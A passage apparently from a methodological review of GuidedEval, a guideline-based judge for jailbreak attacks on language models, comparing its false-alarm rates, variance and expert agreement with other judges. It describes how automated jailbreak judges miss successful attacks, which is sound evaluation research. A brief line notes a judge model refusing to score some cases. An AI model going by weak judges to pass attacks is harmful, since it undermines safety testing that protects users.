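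| Answers a different question | 72.74 | 65.76 | 22.21 | 38.82 | 11.84 | 7.09 |

GuidedEval has the lowest rate in every row, although its lead over the PAIR rating on general advice is only about one point.

These are probably not error rates in the usual sense. GuidedEval, StrongREJECT and PAIR give graded scores, and Huang and colleagues don't state how high a score had to be to count as a false positive. They seem to have averaged the scores. On general advice, the figures for the three yes-or-no judges fit a group of 151 answers, of which the judges passed 54, 93 and 20. PAIR's figure is 10.13%, and 10.13% of 151 is 15.3, which can't be a number of answers but can be a sum of ratings in tenths. If so, GuidedEval's 9.07% means that it found about 9% of the scoring points in these answers on average, not that it wrongly passed 9% of them.

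A strict judge gives low average scores to failed and successful answers alike. GuidedEval's average over all ten attacks is about a third of StrongREJECT's. The ratio is about the same for general advice, reworded questions and garbled text, so GuidedEval may only be stricter on these. Two larger reductions are probably real improvements. GuidedEval gives answers to a different question less than a fifth of StrongREJECT's score. This makes sense because a detailed and convincing answer to the wrong question can earn high ratings for specificity and convincingness but contains little that matches the guideline. GuidedEval also gives reworded questions and garbled text about a tenth of HarmBench's score or less, compared with about a third of HarmBench's score overall.

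However, the way Huang and colleagues selected the answers favors GuidedEval. They sorted the answers using Doubao-1.5-pro, a language model that also served as a judge in the study. Its instructions defined general advice partly as advice that mentions neither key harmful entities nor key steps. A guideline lists these entities and steps, so the sorting had already removed many answers in which GuidedEval would have found something. But Huang and colleagues say that a few of the selected answers did contain harmful information, so some of the points GuidedEval found may have been present.

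A more serious problem is that they give no rate of missed successes. A judge that labeled every answer a failure would score 0% in every row of the table. A real judge came very close to this in *JailMeter*, which compares several judges on 330 human-labeled answers, 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The judge, a method based on Llama Guard, caught none of the 73 and still had an accuracy of 77.88%, because the other 257 answers were failed jailbreaks.

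*JailMeter* also argues that guidelines for individual questions can be too restrictive when a question is open-ended. That would make GuidedEval miss successful attacks, but the paper doesn't test this.

For GuidedEval, only the false alarms are known, and a judge can look much better on one kind of error than on the other. The automated judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the others. Its developers had tuned it to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms in return.

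### Agreement between judge models

GuidedEval is also meant to depend less on the judge model, the language model that applies the guideline. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro score each answer, and calculated the variance of the three scores. The average variance was 0.0077 for GuidedEval, which is 82% to 83% lower than for StrongREJECT (0.0429), HarmBench (0.0435) and the PAIR rating (0.0450).

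The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "at least 76.03%". That figure matches a comparison with StrongREJECT's specificity rating, which is only one part of its score. The reduction is smaller, 72.6%, against the convincingness rating, another part. The minimum is therefore lower than the abstract states if these partial ratings count, and higher if only complete scores do.

Much of the reduction in variance could come from averaging. Suppose three judge models score whether the whole attack succeeded, and their scores are 0, 0 and 1. The variance is 0.222. If they instead score five separate points and differ on only one, their scores might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.0089, which is 25 times smaller. But they could differ on any of the five points, so the expected reduction is a factor of five.

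If the score on each point has variance v and the errors are independent, the average of k points has variance v/k. With GuidedBench's 4.3 points per question, averaging could cut the variance by roughly 77% (1 − 1/4.3), even if the judge models agreed no better on a single point than they do on a whole HarmBench verdict.

Errors within one answer are probably not independent, because a judge model that reads too generously will tend to find several points that aren't there. If the errors on any two points have a correlation of r, the variance becomes

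(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The table shows what the observed variance of 0.0077 would then imply about single points, taking k as 4.3.

| Correlation r | Variance on a single point | Reduction compared with a HarmBench verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.0077 | 82% |

Huang and colleagues do not report r, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgment.

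Judge models also agree more easily when the answer is nearly always no. If they guessed at random but matched the average scores over the ten attacks (14% for GuidedEval and 40% for HarmBench), the variance would be 0.12 for a GuidedEval scoring point (0.14 × 0.86) and 0.24 for a HarmBench verdict (0.40 × 0.60). Guessing would look twice as consistent on a single GuidedEval point as on a HarmBench verdict, even before any averaging. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, would settle the matter if someone calculated it point by point. The judge already writes a yes or no for every point, so this should need no new experiments.

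The lower variance is useful to anyone who wants stable benchmark scores, whatever its cause. A long exam is more reliable than a short one for the same reason. The average scores from the three judge models differed by less than 1.56 percentage points, so a researcher could probably swap one judge for another without changing the results much.

That evidence covers only three strong models, though. Huang and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini but dropped it because it refused to judge 5.5% of the cases. GPT-4o refused 2.44%, and they gave those cases top scores. They conclude that guidelines let researchers use cheaper judge models, but they haven't really tested this on small models.

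Another advantage of GuidedEval, according to Huang and colleagues, is that it uses more of its scale. They measured how evenly the scores above zero are spread, where 1 means that every possible score is equally common. GuidedEval gets 0.92, StrongREJECT 0.66 and the PAIR rating 0.25. An even spread shows that the scores are fine-grained, but it is little evidence that they are accurate, because random scores would be evenly spread too.

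Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four target models, prompted in five ways, and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges, including HarmBench's classifier. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Their accuracy also varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

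The judges did poorly partly because of how the answers were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues labeled only answers that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are guessing on ordinary answers.

Different judges can share blind spots, and GuidedEval's three judge models may share some too, although Schwinn and colleagues did not test GuidedEval. A guideline might remove some of these blind spots by specifying what every judge model should look for. It might also create new ones, because if a guideline leaves out something important, every judge model that follows it will make the same mistake.

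### Agreement with human experts

Huang and colleagues drew 700 cases at random from 32,491 and had two experts label them independently. The experts agreed on 93.43% of the cases. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the first expert on 97.14% and with the second on 94.86%. The other two judge models agreed with the experts a little less often, on between 88.5% and 92.8% of the cases.

If the labels were yes or no, these percentages imply that DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with both experts on only five of the 700 cases. The experts disagreed with each other on 46 cases, and DeepSeek-V3's label matched the first expert's on 31 of them and the second's on 15.

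A case is probably one scoring point in one answer, though Huang and colleagues don't define the term. They tested 38 combinations of attack and target model on 200 questions each. At 4.3 scoring points per question, that comes to about 32,700 points, very close to their total number of cases.

In that case, the experts would often have agreed by chance. If each expert marked points as present at random, at GuidedEval's rate of about 14%, they would agree on about 76% of cases. Their actual agreement of 93% is a little under three quarters of the way from 76% to 100%, which is good but less impressive than 93% sounds.

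The experts' labels show that a language model can apply a guideline much as an expert would, but not that the guideline captures harm. A guideline of only trivial points might produce the highest agreement, since trivial points tend to be easy to spot.

Testing the guidelines themselves would require experts to rate how much whole answers help an attacker, without seeing the scoring points. Researchers could then check whether answers with high completion rates also get high ratings. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with human ratings of whole answers, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for GuidedEval. They point out that even experts have incomplete knowledge and are not an absolute standard, but the comparison would still be worth making with several experts from the relevant fields.

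### Does it help to split the verdict?

The case for GuidedEval depends on several small judgments being easier to get right than one large one, which is not always true. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine people independently judged 40 answers. They rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treated harmful behavior as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on how much it helped someone carry out the behavior. For most topics, a 2 on either scale made the answer a violation.

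The final verdict had a reliability of 0.88, but the two ratings had reliabilities of only 0.54 and 0.63. This can happen because different ratings often lead to the same verdict. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* itself states that separate ratings make disagreements visible but are not evidence of better reliability.

GuidedEval's points are much more concrete than these ratings. Judges have less room to disagree about whether an answer names a type of flour than about whether it makes a crime seem acceptable. The low figures are therefore a good reason to measure agreement on GuidedEval's points, but only weak evidence that it would be low.

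The best evidence in favor of splitting comes from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026), which compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. The six included JADES but not GuidedEval. JADES splits a question into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the answer that bear on each one, and scores them on a five-level scale. Mu used the same judge model, a version of Qwen, for every method except HarmBench's, which has its own classifier.

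JADES did best, with an accuracy of 92.3% on the 400 answers in the JailbreakQR set and 95.2% on *JailMeter*'s 330. It wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed answers in the first set and 3.9% in the second. StrongREJECT was nearly as accurate, at 89.5% and 93.0%, although it uses the same criteria for every question. HarmBench's classifier got 88.3% on the first set and came third on the second.

JADES's lead over StrongREJECT amounts to about 11 answers in the first set and seven in the second, so it isn't very secure. JADES also introduced the first set, which may have favored its method, but it led on the second set too, which came from another group. Splitting a question into parts probably helps somewhat. Since JADES produces its sub-questions automatically, these results aren't evidence for guidelines that experts have written or reviewed.

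The judge model may matter more than the method. *JailMeter* reports that StrongREJECT's method, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, had an accuracy of 80.89% on the same 330 answers, 12 points below Mu's result, and caught only 25.71% of the real jailbreaks. Some other settings may have differed, but a gap of this size suggests that Huang and colleagues were right to worry about dependence on the judge model. If GuidedEval is stable across judge models, that would be more useful than a lead of two or three points in accuracy.

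GuidedEval can't score an answer without a guideline for the question, so to test it in the same way, someone would first have to write guidelines for the 260 questions behind JailbreakQR and the 60 behind *JailMeter*'s set. JADES and StrongREJECT can score answers to any question without this preparation, which may be one reason comparisons include them and leave GuidedEval out.

It may also explain why researchers can approve of GuidedBench without using it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They write that GuidedBench's criteria for choosing questions raise valid concerns about older question sets. Their results support this, since Vicuna complied with 58% of JailbreakBench's requests within five attempts, without any attack. They used JailbreakBench's requests anyway, with HarmBench's judge, which had the best balance of reliability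 and efficiency among the several they compared. They still call judge reliability an open challenge.
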